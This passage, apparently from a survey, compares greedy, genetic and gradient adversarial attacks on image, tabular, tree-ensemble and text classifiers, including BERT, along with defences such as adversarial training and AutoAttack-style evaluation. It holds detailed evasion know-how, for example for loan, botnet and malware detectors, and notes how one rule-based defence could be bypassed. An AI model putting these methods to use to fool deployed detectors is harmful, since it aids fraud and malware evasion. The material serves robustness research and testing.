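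The evolutionary attack raised the target's probability to at least 99.9% in 716 of 1,000 runs, compared with 549 for the gradient attack. But the gradient attack produced the target class in all 1,000 runs, which is the usual definition of success. It took five fixed steps without checking whether it had reached 99.9%, while the evolutionary attack continued until it reached that threshold or ran out of generations. Chitic and colleagues say they did not set out to compare performance. The attacks had the same noise limits, but their stopping rules differ too much to rank them by these two counts.

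Their analysis of the altered images is more useful. They took 437 cases in which both attacks passed 99.9% and tried the images on the other networks. None of the evolutionary images made another network give the target class, while 5.4% of the gradient images did. When they cut the images into quarters and shuffled the quarters, the original network still gave the target class for 41.8% of the gradient images and 4.5% of the evolutionary ones.

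The gradient attack apparently added features resembling the target class in several parts of the image. The evolutionary attack added something closer to random noise, which worked only when intact and only on the network it was made to attack. This fits the idea that a long search guided by one model's scores tends to exploit that model's quirks. It also suggests that an evolutionary attack on a single surrogate is a poor choice for making a different network give a particular label.

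### Both searches on the same image networks

In *BreakingBED*, Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) ran a greedy and a genetic attack on the same CIFAR-10 networks, most of them compressed to fit on small devices. The greedy attack, LocalSearch, perturbs a few pixels and then searches greedily around them. The genetic attack, GenAttack, used 16 candidates. They count a network as broken once its accuracy falls to 10%, the level of random guessing.

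GenAttack broke every network except those with binary weights, which were more resistant. LocalSearch broke none of them in 200 iterations, even though its noise limit was twice as high. This favours genetic search, but the study doesn't match the number of queries, and an iteration of LocalSearch involves a different amount of work from a generation of GenAttack. LocalSearch is also an early and fairly simple method, so its failure is weak evidence about how a newer greedy attack such as GreedyPixel would perform.

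Vemparala and colleagues also measured how often GenAttack reached its target class on ImageNet. After 200 generations with six candidates, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 21.3%, but the model output the target class for only 12.8% of the images. Success rates that count any wrong label, like those for GreedyPixel, can therefore greatly overstate how well an attack would produce one particular wrong label.

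## Comparing the two methods on tabular data and decision trees

An attacker can usually change one word or pixel without having to change another, but the fields of a table depend on one another more closely. A loan application or a network traffic record has to obey rules, and an alteration that breaks a rule is useless even if it fools the classifier. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that quarantines any record that breaks a rule and sends the attacker an ordinary rejection.

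### Rules that a valid record must obey

The rules are of four kinds:

- Some fields are fixed. In one set of loan data, the lender controls 19 fields, so an applicant can't alter them.
- Fields have limits. A network packet, for instance, can't exceed 1,500 bytes.
- Fields have types. A number of accounts must be whole. A category such as the purpose of a loan usually takes up several columns, with a 1 in one of them and zeros in the rest, so changing the category changes two columns at once.
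- Fields are related. An applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

The loan data contain a harder relation. If L is the amount, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of payments, the instalment must be

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. An attacker who lowers the amount to $9,000 must also lower the instalment to $298.93. A search that changes one field at a time and requires a valid record after every step can't do this, because changing either field alone makes the record invalid.

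The search can pass through invalid records if the attacker can measure how invalid they are. For a rule that a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b), so a record with 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 2. For a rule that a = b, the penalty is |a − b|. The genetic attack MoEvA2, which later papers call MOEVA, minimises the sum of these penalties as one of its three objectives.

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues showed how much the rules affect an attack's success. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient attack on images, against one neural network trained on the loan data and another trained to detect botnet traffic. PGD changed the predicted label of 22% of the loans and all the botnet records, but every altered record broke a rule. When a solver repaired these records, the networks classified them correctly again. With the penalties added to its loss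 function, the attack succeeded on 9.85% of the loans and none of the botnet records, where 360 relations pulled the gradient in conflicting directions. MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48% of the loans and 100% of the botnet records.

### Best-first, genetic and gradient attacks on twenty networks

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, compared the methods more widely, on four datasets:

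| Dataset | Cases attacked | Records | Features | Relations between fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | Loans that borrowers failed to repay | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 |
| CTU | Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| WiDS | Intensive-care patients who died | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |

They trained five kinds of neural network on each. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs parts of the input against one another. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME first learns to fill in missing values.

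BF* is a best-first search that splits each numerical field into 150 bins and runs for up to 100 iterations. MOEVA creates 100 children in each of 100 generations. CAPGD is a gradient attack that takes only ten steps. It improves on the 2021 gradient attack by halving its step size when progress stalls, starting from a random point as well as from the original record, and repairing the record after each step. If a field is calculated from others, as the instalment is, the repair recalculates it. On the loan data, TabNet's robust accuracy under CAPGD was 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it.

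The fourth attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on whatever cases are left. All four attacks could move a record by a distance of at most 0.5. An altered record that broke a rule counted as a failure. These are some of the robust accuracies, measured only on the class the attacker wants to escape:

| Dataset and victim | No attack | BF* | MOEVA | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
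| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.2% | 18.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 93.2% | 58.2% | 72.6% | 58.0% |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0% | 52.6% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 73.1% | 13.9% | 10.2% | 5.3% |

MOEVA did more damage than BF* on 17 of the 20 networks, tied on two and did less on one, the STG network for loans. BF* had almost no effect on the other three STG networks, so its better result on loans doesn't seem to reflect a general weakness of the STG design.

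This result is strong evidence for genetic search, but it is a poor test of greedy search because BF*, unlike MOEVA, cannot account for relations between fields, though it does handle categories and whole numbers. BF* also isn't plain greedy search, and the study includes no adaptive greedy attack with penalties or repairs, which might do much better.

The study's distance measure may also favour MOEVA. The limit applies to the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. With fields scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can change one field by 0.5 or 25 fields by 0.1 each with the same L2 norm. Spreading the change out is often more effective, but a search that alters one field at a time needs 25 steps to change 25 fields.

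Neither MOEVA nor CAPGD was clearly stronger. CAPGD left a lower robust accuracy on ten networks and MOEVA on eight, and they tied on two. CAPGD did better on every WiDS network but failed completely on CTU. In at least one of five runs, MOEVA successfully altered 953 records that neither CAPGD nor BF* altered successfully in any run. CAPGD had 477 such records and BF* had five. This count is slightly unfair to BF*, which gave the same results in every run and so gained nothing from the repetition.

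CAPGD took between 1 and 9 seconds per network, MOEVA between 48 and 165, and BF* between 12 and 10,472. BF* was faster than MOEVA on five networks, four of them trained on the small URL dataset, and slower on the other 15. The number of bins probably explains the difference in speed. If all 186 WiDS fields were numerical and open to change, one BF* step could have 186 × 149 = 27,714 candidates, while a MOEVA generation has 100.

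CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA because its gradient attack, CAPGD, handled the easy cases first. On CTU, CAA was slightly slower because CAPGD took time but didn't succeed on any record. An attacker who has the model's weights should therefore usually try a gradient attack first and use genetic search only for the records on which it fails.

### Ten times as many generations

Several CTU networks seemed to withstand every attack. Simonetto and colleagues then varied the number of MOEVA generations in CAA:

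| Generations | RLN | VIME | TabTransformer | STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.8% | 76.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 100 | 94.0% | 40.8% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 200 | 24.1% | 6.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.3% |

RLN's robust accuracy of 94.0% thus came from stopping the search too early. Giving the gradient attack more steps made no difference on these networks.

The result was predictable from the 2021 study, in which MoEvA2's success rate against a CTU network rose from 12.92% after 100 generations to 99.48% after 500. During a trial run, Simonetto and colleagues noticed that the probability of the original class was falling steadily but had not yet reached the threshold. They raised the limit to 1,000 generations for that dataset, yet the 2024 comparison used only 100. An attacker or tester can also check whether the best fitness is still improving when the search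 stops. If it is, the success rate reflects the stopping rule more than the victim's robustness.

TabTransformer and STG may really be robust on this dataset. Even when the attack had ten times the permitted distance and 100 generations, STG scored 95.3% and TabTransformer 86.5%. This may be because they rely on fields the attacker can't change, in which case no search would succeed.

Another of the team's tests shows that the search misses attacks that exist. On the STG network for loans, CAA left a robust accuracy of 38.5% with a distance limit of 1, but 48.9% with a limit of 5. Every attack allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so an ideal search would do at least as well with the larger limit. CAA apparently searched the larger space less effectively.

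### Networks and rules designed to resist

Simonetto and colleagues also attacked networks that had been adversarially trained on records altered by PGD. This defence sometimes helped a great deal. RLN's robust accuracy against CAA rose from 0.0% to 63.0% on the loans and from 10.8% to 56.2% on URL. The gains were smaller for RLN on WiDS, from 60.9% to 66.6%, and for VIME on the loans, from 2.4% to 10.4%.

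Some of the trained networks were useless. TabNet classified none of the bad loans correctly even without an attack, and caught only 0.2% of the botnet traffic. High scores can also mislead, because these accuracies cover only one class. A network that labelled every patient as likely to die would score 100% and resist every attack. TabNet's accuracy on WiDS rose from 79.7% to 98.4% after the training, perhaps partly because it predicted death more often.

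The CTU results are also doubtful. After adversarial training, RLN scored 97.1% against CAA with 100 generations of genetic search. Without adversarial training, it scored 94.0% against the same attack but 0% when the search ran for 1,000 generations.

The 2021 study tried a different defence, which adds rules to the table. For a pair of important fields, the developer adds a yes-or-no field that records whether exactly one of the two is above its average. An attacker who pushes one field across its average must also change the new field. The defence lowered MoEvA2's success rate from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to zero on the botnet network.

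This defence depends on the search not recalculating the new field when it changes the old ones. The new field adds no information to the old ones, and an attacker who knows the rule can recalculate it after each change, much as CAPGD recalculates an instalment. If the victim's own software computes the field, the attacker doesn't have to. Simonetto and colleagues gave MoEvA2 the rules but no step for recalculating the field, so the defence may do little against a search that includes one.

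### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

For a single decision tree, the attacker needs no search method. Each leaf corresponds to a box, such as all applicants with an income above $40,000 and debts of at most $5,000. The attacker lists the leaves with the target class, measures the distance from the target sample to each box, and picks the nearest. An applicant with an income of $38,000 and debts of $4,000 would need just over $2,000 more income to reach the example leaf. Relations between fields complicate the calculation, because the nearest point in the box may not be a valid record.

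An ensemble is much harder because the attacker must choose one leaf in every tree, and all the chosen boxes must overlap. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph write this as a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable represents each test in the trees, such as whether pixel 5 is below 0.2, and another variable represents each leaf. The constraints require that:

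- the tests agree with one another, so that a pixel below 0.2 is also below 0.7;
- each tree has exactly one active leaf, which matches the outcomes of its tests;
- the values of the active leaves add up to the wrong label.

The solver then finds the smallest change that satisfies all of this. An attacker can add rules for valid records as further constraints.

Their approximate method is an adaptive greedy search for attacks that change few features. In each round, it makes the single feature change that moves the ensemble's total furthest towards the wrong label. Testing every possible value of every feature separately would take too long with thousands of trees, so the program sends all the one-feature variants down each tree together and skips any branch that would require a second change.

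Kantchelian and colleagues compared how much an attacker must change an image to fool different kinds of classifier trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. On 100 images that every model classified correctly, a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and a random forest of 80 trees could be fooled with the smallest changes under all four distance measures. Both ensembles misclassified at most 0.25% of test images. An SVM with a curved boundary seemed the hardest to fool. However, the attacks on the tree ensembles were exact, while those on the SVM and the neural network were heuristic and may have missed smaller changes, so the real difference may be smaller.

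The team used the greedy search mainly for defence. Before the program built each new tree, the search altered up to 28 pixels in each training image, producing more than 11 million altered images over 1,000 rounds. The resulting ensemble withstood changes to a few pixels better than any other model in the comparison, but was easier to fool than the original ensemble under the other three distance measures. It was also too complicated for the exact method, which hadn't finished after a day.

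### A greedy search from leaf to leaf

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, by Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, approaches the problem from the other end. The attack starts with an input that the ensemble already misclassifies and brings it closer to the original:

1. Record which leaf the current input reaches in each tree.
2. Consider every valid combination of leaves that differs from this one in a single tree.
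3. Among those that still give the wrong label, move to the one whose box lies closest to the original input.
4. Stop when no such move reduces the distance.

The search can ignore most of the trees at each step. Moving the input closer requires crossing an edge of its current box, so only the trees that define the edges it touches can help.

Choosing a leaf at each step instead of a feature makes a large difference because reaching a leaf may require changing several features at once, up to four in a tree of depth four. In one of the paper's examples, an input with two features is at the corner of its box, and moving either feature alone towards the original restores the correct label. A search that changes one feature at a time stops there, while the leaf search can change both together and continue.

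On a boosted ensemble for MNIST digits, a greedy search over single features changed images by an average of 0.229 in the L2 norm, compared with 0.108 for the leaf search. A wider search, which let other trees change leaves as a side effect, reduced the average to 0.081 but took 2.37 seconds per image instead of 0.105. These results suggest that what counts as a single change in a greedy search can matter as much as the rule for choosing among changes.

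The exact solver shows how much each heuristic leaves on the table. These results are for MNIST, with changes measured by the largest alteration to any pixel:

| Attack | Size of change, relative to the smallest possible | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 1 | 375 |
| Leaf search | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube | 4 | 4.42 |
| HSJA | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

Cube makes random changes, while HSJA and SignOPT follow the decision boundary using only the victim's labels. None of the three uses the trees' internal structure, so the leaf search's lead comes largely from its access to every threshold and leaf. The comparison includes no genetic attack.

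### Genetic search on forests

The main evidence on genetic search against trees comes from tabular data. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 against four random forests and compared it with an earlier attack by Nicolas Papernot's group, in a version that ignores the rules valid data must follow.

| Random forest | MoEvA2 success rate | Rule-blind attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 41.51% | 0% |
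| Botnet traffic | 5.41% | 0% |
| Malware | 39.30% | 0% |
| Phishing addresses | 31.89% | 8.50% |

These rates are far below the 97.48% and 100% that MoEvA2 achieved on the neural networks for loans and botnet traffic. Either the forests were more robust, or the search was less effective on them. A forest's score changes in steps, so a small mutation often leaves fitness unchanged.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, provide evidence for the second explanation. They attacked a random forest and XGBoost, a popular boosted ensemble, with CAA. Its gradient stage can't run on trees, so the results come from genetic search alone:

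| Victim | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no attack | 64.6% | 95.9% | 49.3% |
| Random forest, attacked | 27.5% | 48.3% | 11.0% |
| XGBoost, no attack | 67.9% | 97.4% | 80.4% |
| XGBoost, attacked | 10.3% | 16.3% | 35.7% |

They also tested the trees on records altered to fool other models. Loan records altered to fool the neural network VIME reduced the random forest's robust accuracy to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% for the attack on the forest itself. Genetic search had therefore missed many attacks within the same distance limit. An attacker with full access to the forest would have done better here by attacking a neural network trained on the same data, probably because that network has a gradient to follow.

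Transferred attacks were weaker than direct ones on the other two datasets. The best of them left the forest at 76.3% on phishing addresses, well above the direct attack's 48.3%, and at 11.9% on patients, slightly above the direct attack's 11.0%. Without exact solutions, we don't know how far the forest's true robustness lies below these figures. The solver from Kantchelian and colleagues could determine this for small forests, at least where the rules are linear.

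### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained once on artificial tables. The user gives it labelled records from a table it has never seen as context, and it classifies new records without further training. Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, against an attacker who knows both the weights and the context.

| Victim and dataset | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
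|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| TabPFNv2, phishing addresses | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL, loans | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| TabICL, phishing addresses | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |

The genetic stage made a large difference, especially for TabICL on phishing addresses, where the gradient attack alone made the model look fairly robust. More generations helped here too, and raising the number from 50 to 200 more than halved the robust accuracy of both models on phishing addresses.

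The context affects a surrogate attack much as training data do. When the attacker's copy of TabPFNv2 had exactly the victim's context, the altered loan records reduced the victim's robust accuracy to 9.2%. Robust accuracy was 32.6% when the copy had different records from the same source, and 46.0% when it had only a tenth of the victim's context. Keeping the context secret therefore gives some protection. But loan records altered to attack VIME reduced TabPFNv2's robust accuracy to 9.9%, so an attacker who picks the right surrogate may not need the context.

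Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged and replaces records in its context with altered ones that keep their correct labels. When CAPGD made the alterations, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on phishing addresses rose to 94.7% against CAPGD but only to 25.9% against CAA, barely above its value without the defence. When CAA made them, robust accuracy against CAA was 69.4%.

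### Counting invalid records

Recent benchmarks differ in how they handle altered records that break a rule. The 2024 study counts them as failed attacks, while *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) leaves them out and reports accuracy on the rest. Suppose an attacker alters 100 records that the victim classifies correctly, 60 of the results are invalid, and 30 of the 40 valid ones fool the victim. Robust accuracy is 70% if the invalid records count as failed attacks and 25% if they are left out.

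That paper finds that kernel machines, which include SVMs with curved boundaries, resist a rule-aware gradient attack better than a neural network on phishing and bank marketing data, but worse on Adult, a census dataset. If more of the altered records were invalid for one model than for another, the comparison would cover different cases for each model.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present a tool called AURORA that gives partial credit. It counts a successful attack in full up to a certain distance from the original record and then reduces its weight, to 55% at one and a half times that distance and 10% at twice the distance. The limit is

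2C + the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical fields,

where C is the number of categorical fields. Changing one category adds 2 to the distance, so an attacker could change every category in a record and still receive full credit. The tool's tests for invalid records also cover only the coding of categories, so a loan with the wrong instalment would pass. As the paper describes it, even the penalty for a badly coded category applies only to records beyond the distance limit.

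Another benchmark, *FraudBench* (2026), measures how conclusions about robustness change with the evaluation protocol. It notes that TabularBench, a general-purpose benchmark with a large leaderboard of neural networks for tabular data, isn't organised around the tree-based models that financial firms use in production, or around success rates that account for whether altered records are feasible. Both points matter when comparing greedy and genetic search. The choice of search method counts most for trees, which have no gradient to follow, and a method that often produces infeasible records can look strong if feasibility isn't checked.

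## When robustness to one attack does not extend to another

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing within its budget. A longer or different kind of search might still succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no method works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 cases right, and two attacks each leave 60 of them standing. The number that survive both attacks depends on how far their successes overlap:

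- If both attacks break the same 40 cases, 60 survive.
- If their successes are independent, about 36 survive.
- If they have no successes in common, 20 survive.

If a of n cases survive one attack and b survive the other, the number that survive both is at most the smaller of a and b. It is at least a + b − n, or zero if that is negative. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the most successful attack for each image and then averaging, instead of reporting the attack that did best on average.

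The joint figure is meaningful only if both attacks obey the same budget and rules. It also assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked. An attacker with an exact copy of the victim can check this, but one who has to submit deletion requests and wait for the victim to retrain may get only one try.

Robustness may not even extend to the same attack on different data, as the omission attacks on naive Bayes showed.

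### Misleading gradients

A gradient attack can fail on a classifier that is easy to fool if the gradient is useless. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause this. The defence may include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful slope. It may add randomness, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. Or it may pass the input through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient becomes tiny or enormous.

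"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The defence's designers built a special gradient attack, and CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed at 50%. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as normal but replaced each jump between zero and one with a ramp when they calculated the gradient. Accuracy fell to 1%, with about half as much noise as the designers' attack used.

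The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images with their correct labels. Robust accuracy was then 80% under their own attack but 30% under the new one. A network with adversarial training but no encoding had 47%, so the encoding seems to have reduced robustness.

A second defence randomly resized each image and added a border of random width. The strongest attack its designers tried reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions of the image and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked all ten times out of ten.

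The thermometer results had contained a warning. Images altered to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, whereas the attack with full access to the victim left it at 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of misleading gradients:

- Attacks without access to the weights do better than gradient attacks that use them.
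- A single gradient step does better than many.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with an unlimited budget.

A defence that shows none of these signs may still have misleading gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticise other researchers for treating the list of signs as a conclusive test of defences that add random noise.

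### Four attacks on the same networks

Score-based searches don't depend on gradients, which is how GenAttack got past defences such as image compression. But they can miss errors that a gradient attack finds easily, so a tester needs both. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined them in AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of four attacks succeeds:

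- APGD-CE is a gradient attack that raises the cross-entropy loss and halves its step size when progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR is the same attack with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces an error.
- Square Attack is the random search over square patches of noise.

The second loss fixes a problem with the first, cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the correct class's probability. If a network is extremely confident, the computer rounds that probability to 1 and the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction.

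Take a network that gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct. Its probability is 87%. If the scores become 500, 300 and 100, the probability rounds to 1. The DLR loss divides the correct class's lead over the runner-up by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5.

Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this value unchanged.

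Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks, and more than 30 points lower for eight. These are the robust accuracies of four CIFAR-10 networks, labelled by the first author of the paper that introduced each one:

| Network | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
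|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (2018) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Pang (2020) | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Chan (2020) | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Xiao (2020) | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

Square Attack, which uses random search, did much better than any gradient attack on Xiao's network, where FAB did not succeed on any input. On Chan's network, robust accuracy was 71.4% under Square Attack but only 2.1% under APGD-CE. Pang's network seemed almost fully robust to APGD-CE but had no robustness to APGD with the other loss. Square Attack also had the best result, or tied for it, on all nine MNIST networks.

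Using several attacks mainly guards against one of them failing badly. On Madry's network, 44.0% of images survived all four attacks, barely fewer than the 44.3% that survived the best single attack. Only about 7% would have survived all four if the attacks' successes had been independent, so the attacks mostly broke the same images.

AutoAttack is less useful for classifiers such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, because three of its attacks need gradients and a tester can't run them directly on these models.

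### Errors that exhaustive checking finds

If a text is short and the permitted changes are few, a tester can try them all. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for small networks that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Up to three letters could change, each to one neighbouring key on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so the number of altered versions is

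26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951.

The largest case in the test had about 1.4 million. Huang and colleagues compared exhaustive checking with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose the changes. They also used HotFlip for adversarial training.

| Training | No attack | HotFlip | Exhaustive checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
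| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training made the network more robust to typos, but much less than its results against HotFlip suggested. The training raised accuracy under exhaustive checking from 10.3% to 25.8%. HotFlip lowered the trained network's accuracy by only about four points, but for 49% of all the test sentences, it missed a typo that causes a misclassification.

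HotFlip missed some errors that a single typo could cause. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in the sentence above changed the label from negative to positive. An adaptive greedy search that ran the network on all 26 single changes would have found this typo in its first round, so HotFlip probably missed it because of its gradient estimates, not because it greedily chose one change at a time.

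HotFlip missed far fewer errors when the search space was smaller. In a test that replaced words with synonyms, no sentence had more than 5,136 variants. The adversarially trained network scored 76.8% against HotFlip and 74.6% when every variant was checked.

### Training against one attack and testing with another

The HotFlip results raise the question of whether adversarial training protects a classifier only against the attack that produced the training examples. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) tested this on text with four attacks. TextFooler uses ranked greedy search. BFF is a best-first search that hides each word in turn to find which positions matter, then tries synonyms there. The other two were random sampling and a version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. All four chose from the same synonyms, could change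 at most 10% of the words, and were limited to 2,000 evaluations per text.

Some models learned from texts that the attack had altered once, before retraining began. Others learned from new altered texts at every training step, so that the attack kept up with the changing model. These are the robust accuracies of BERT on IMDB film reviews:

| Training | TextFooler | BFF | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
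| Ordinary | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% | 73.1% |
| TextFooler, once | 77.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 67.7% |
| TextFooler, at every step | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% | 81.1% |
| BFF, once | 76.9% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| BFF, at every step | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Training once on TextFooler's examples raised robust accuracy by 7.3 points against TextFooler but by only 2.6 points against both BFF and the genetic attack, and it made the model weaker against random sampling. Training at every step with BFF carried over much better, raising robust accuracy by 29.1 points against BFF and 27.8 against the genetic attack. It also protected the model slightly better against TextFooler than training with TextFooler did.

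On a second dataset, made up of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, training once on TextFooler's examples also protected well against other attacks. It added 7.3 points against TextFooler and about 11 against both BFF and the genetic attack. The weak protection on IMDB therefore does not hold for every dataset.

Running BFF at every step made training on IMDB about 271 times slower. A much simpler method added 12 random synonym versions of each review to the training data, without any search. Training then took 11.5 times as long as usual, and the model's accuracy was 60.1% when a review counted as wrong if either BFF or TextFooler could break it. Training once on BFF's examples took 60 times as long as usual, and accuracy by the same measure was 54.3%.

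Protection is less likely to carry over when two attacks can make different kinds of changes. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on fast attacks whose results wouldn't work in practice, then tested them with slower, realistic ones. For text, the fast attack introduced typos and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the fast attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, a gradient attack that keeps related fields consistent. For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, a genetic search that edits the program file itself and checks that the program still runs.

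| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on the cheap attack | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on the attack that takes less compute gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by comparing the directions in which each pair of attacks moved an input. For botnets the directions were nearly the same, with an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.97, and on Neris both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other field. For malware the cosine was only 0.39. For text it was about 0.9, but the typo attack's examples covered less of the space than TextFooler's.

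Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the malware detector, a random forest, on examples from MoEvA2, which uses genetic search, as AIMED does. The detector's accuracy against AIMED was 75.8%, no better than with ordinary training. MoEvA2 alters the numbers that describe a program, and in this experiment it mostly altered those for byte frequencies. AIMED also changed the numbers that represent which functions a program imports. Protection therefore seems to depend more on what an attack can change than on how it searches.

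Adding more training examples from the attacks that need little compute made no difference either. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if such examples don't help at a small scale, they never will, which is a strong claim to base on two tasks.

The perfect botnet scores also warrant some caution, because FENCE is a gradient-based attack and the study didn't test these networks with a genetic search. In the later tests on CTU traffic, some networks withstood the gradient attack but not a long genetic search.

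### Combining attacks today

AutoAttack is still the usual test for images. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls it the de facto standard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats three pieces of advice from a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and others:

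- Design attacks for the particular defence.
- Use several different kinds of attack.
- Check that each attack has stopped improving.

AutoAttack does the second and checks convergence automatically, but its fixed settings can't replace an attack designed for the defence.

*Adversarial Frontiers* adds that when a model is tested at only one budget, a failed attack can look like robustness. Testing at several budgets shows whether the attack behaves sensibly as the budget grows. The paper also lists newer combinations of attacks. One tunes AutoAttack's settings automatically, another is for attacks that change only a few pixels, and a third, AutoAE, uses greedy search to set how many iterations each attack gets.

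Combining attacks is meant to expose weaknesses that a single attack can miss, but averaging the results can hide them. According to the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026), a benchmark tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The models' average robustness improved, but their worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because an attacker chooses changes that cause errors.

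CAA showed on tabular data that a tester can combine attacks without multiplying the computation, by running the fastest attack first and the slower ones only on the inputs that survive it. The order doesn't affect the final robust accuracy, as long as no attack's result depends on the attacks run before it.

### Guarantees against every word substitution

Adding more attacks can lower a classifier's measured robust accuracy, but it can't prove the remaining cases are safe. Interval bounds can sometimes prove this without testing the altered texts one by one. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applied them to film reviews with a median of 10^31 altered versions.

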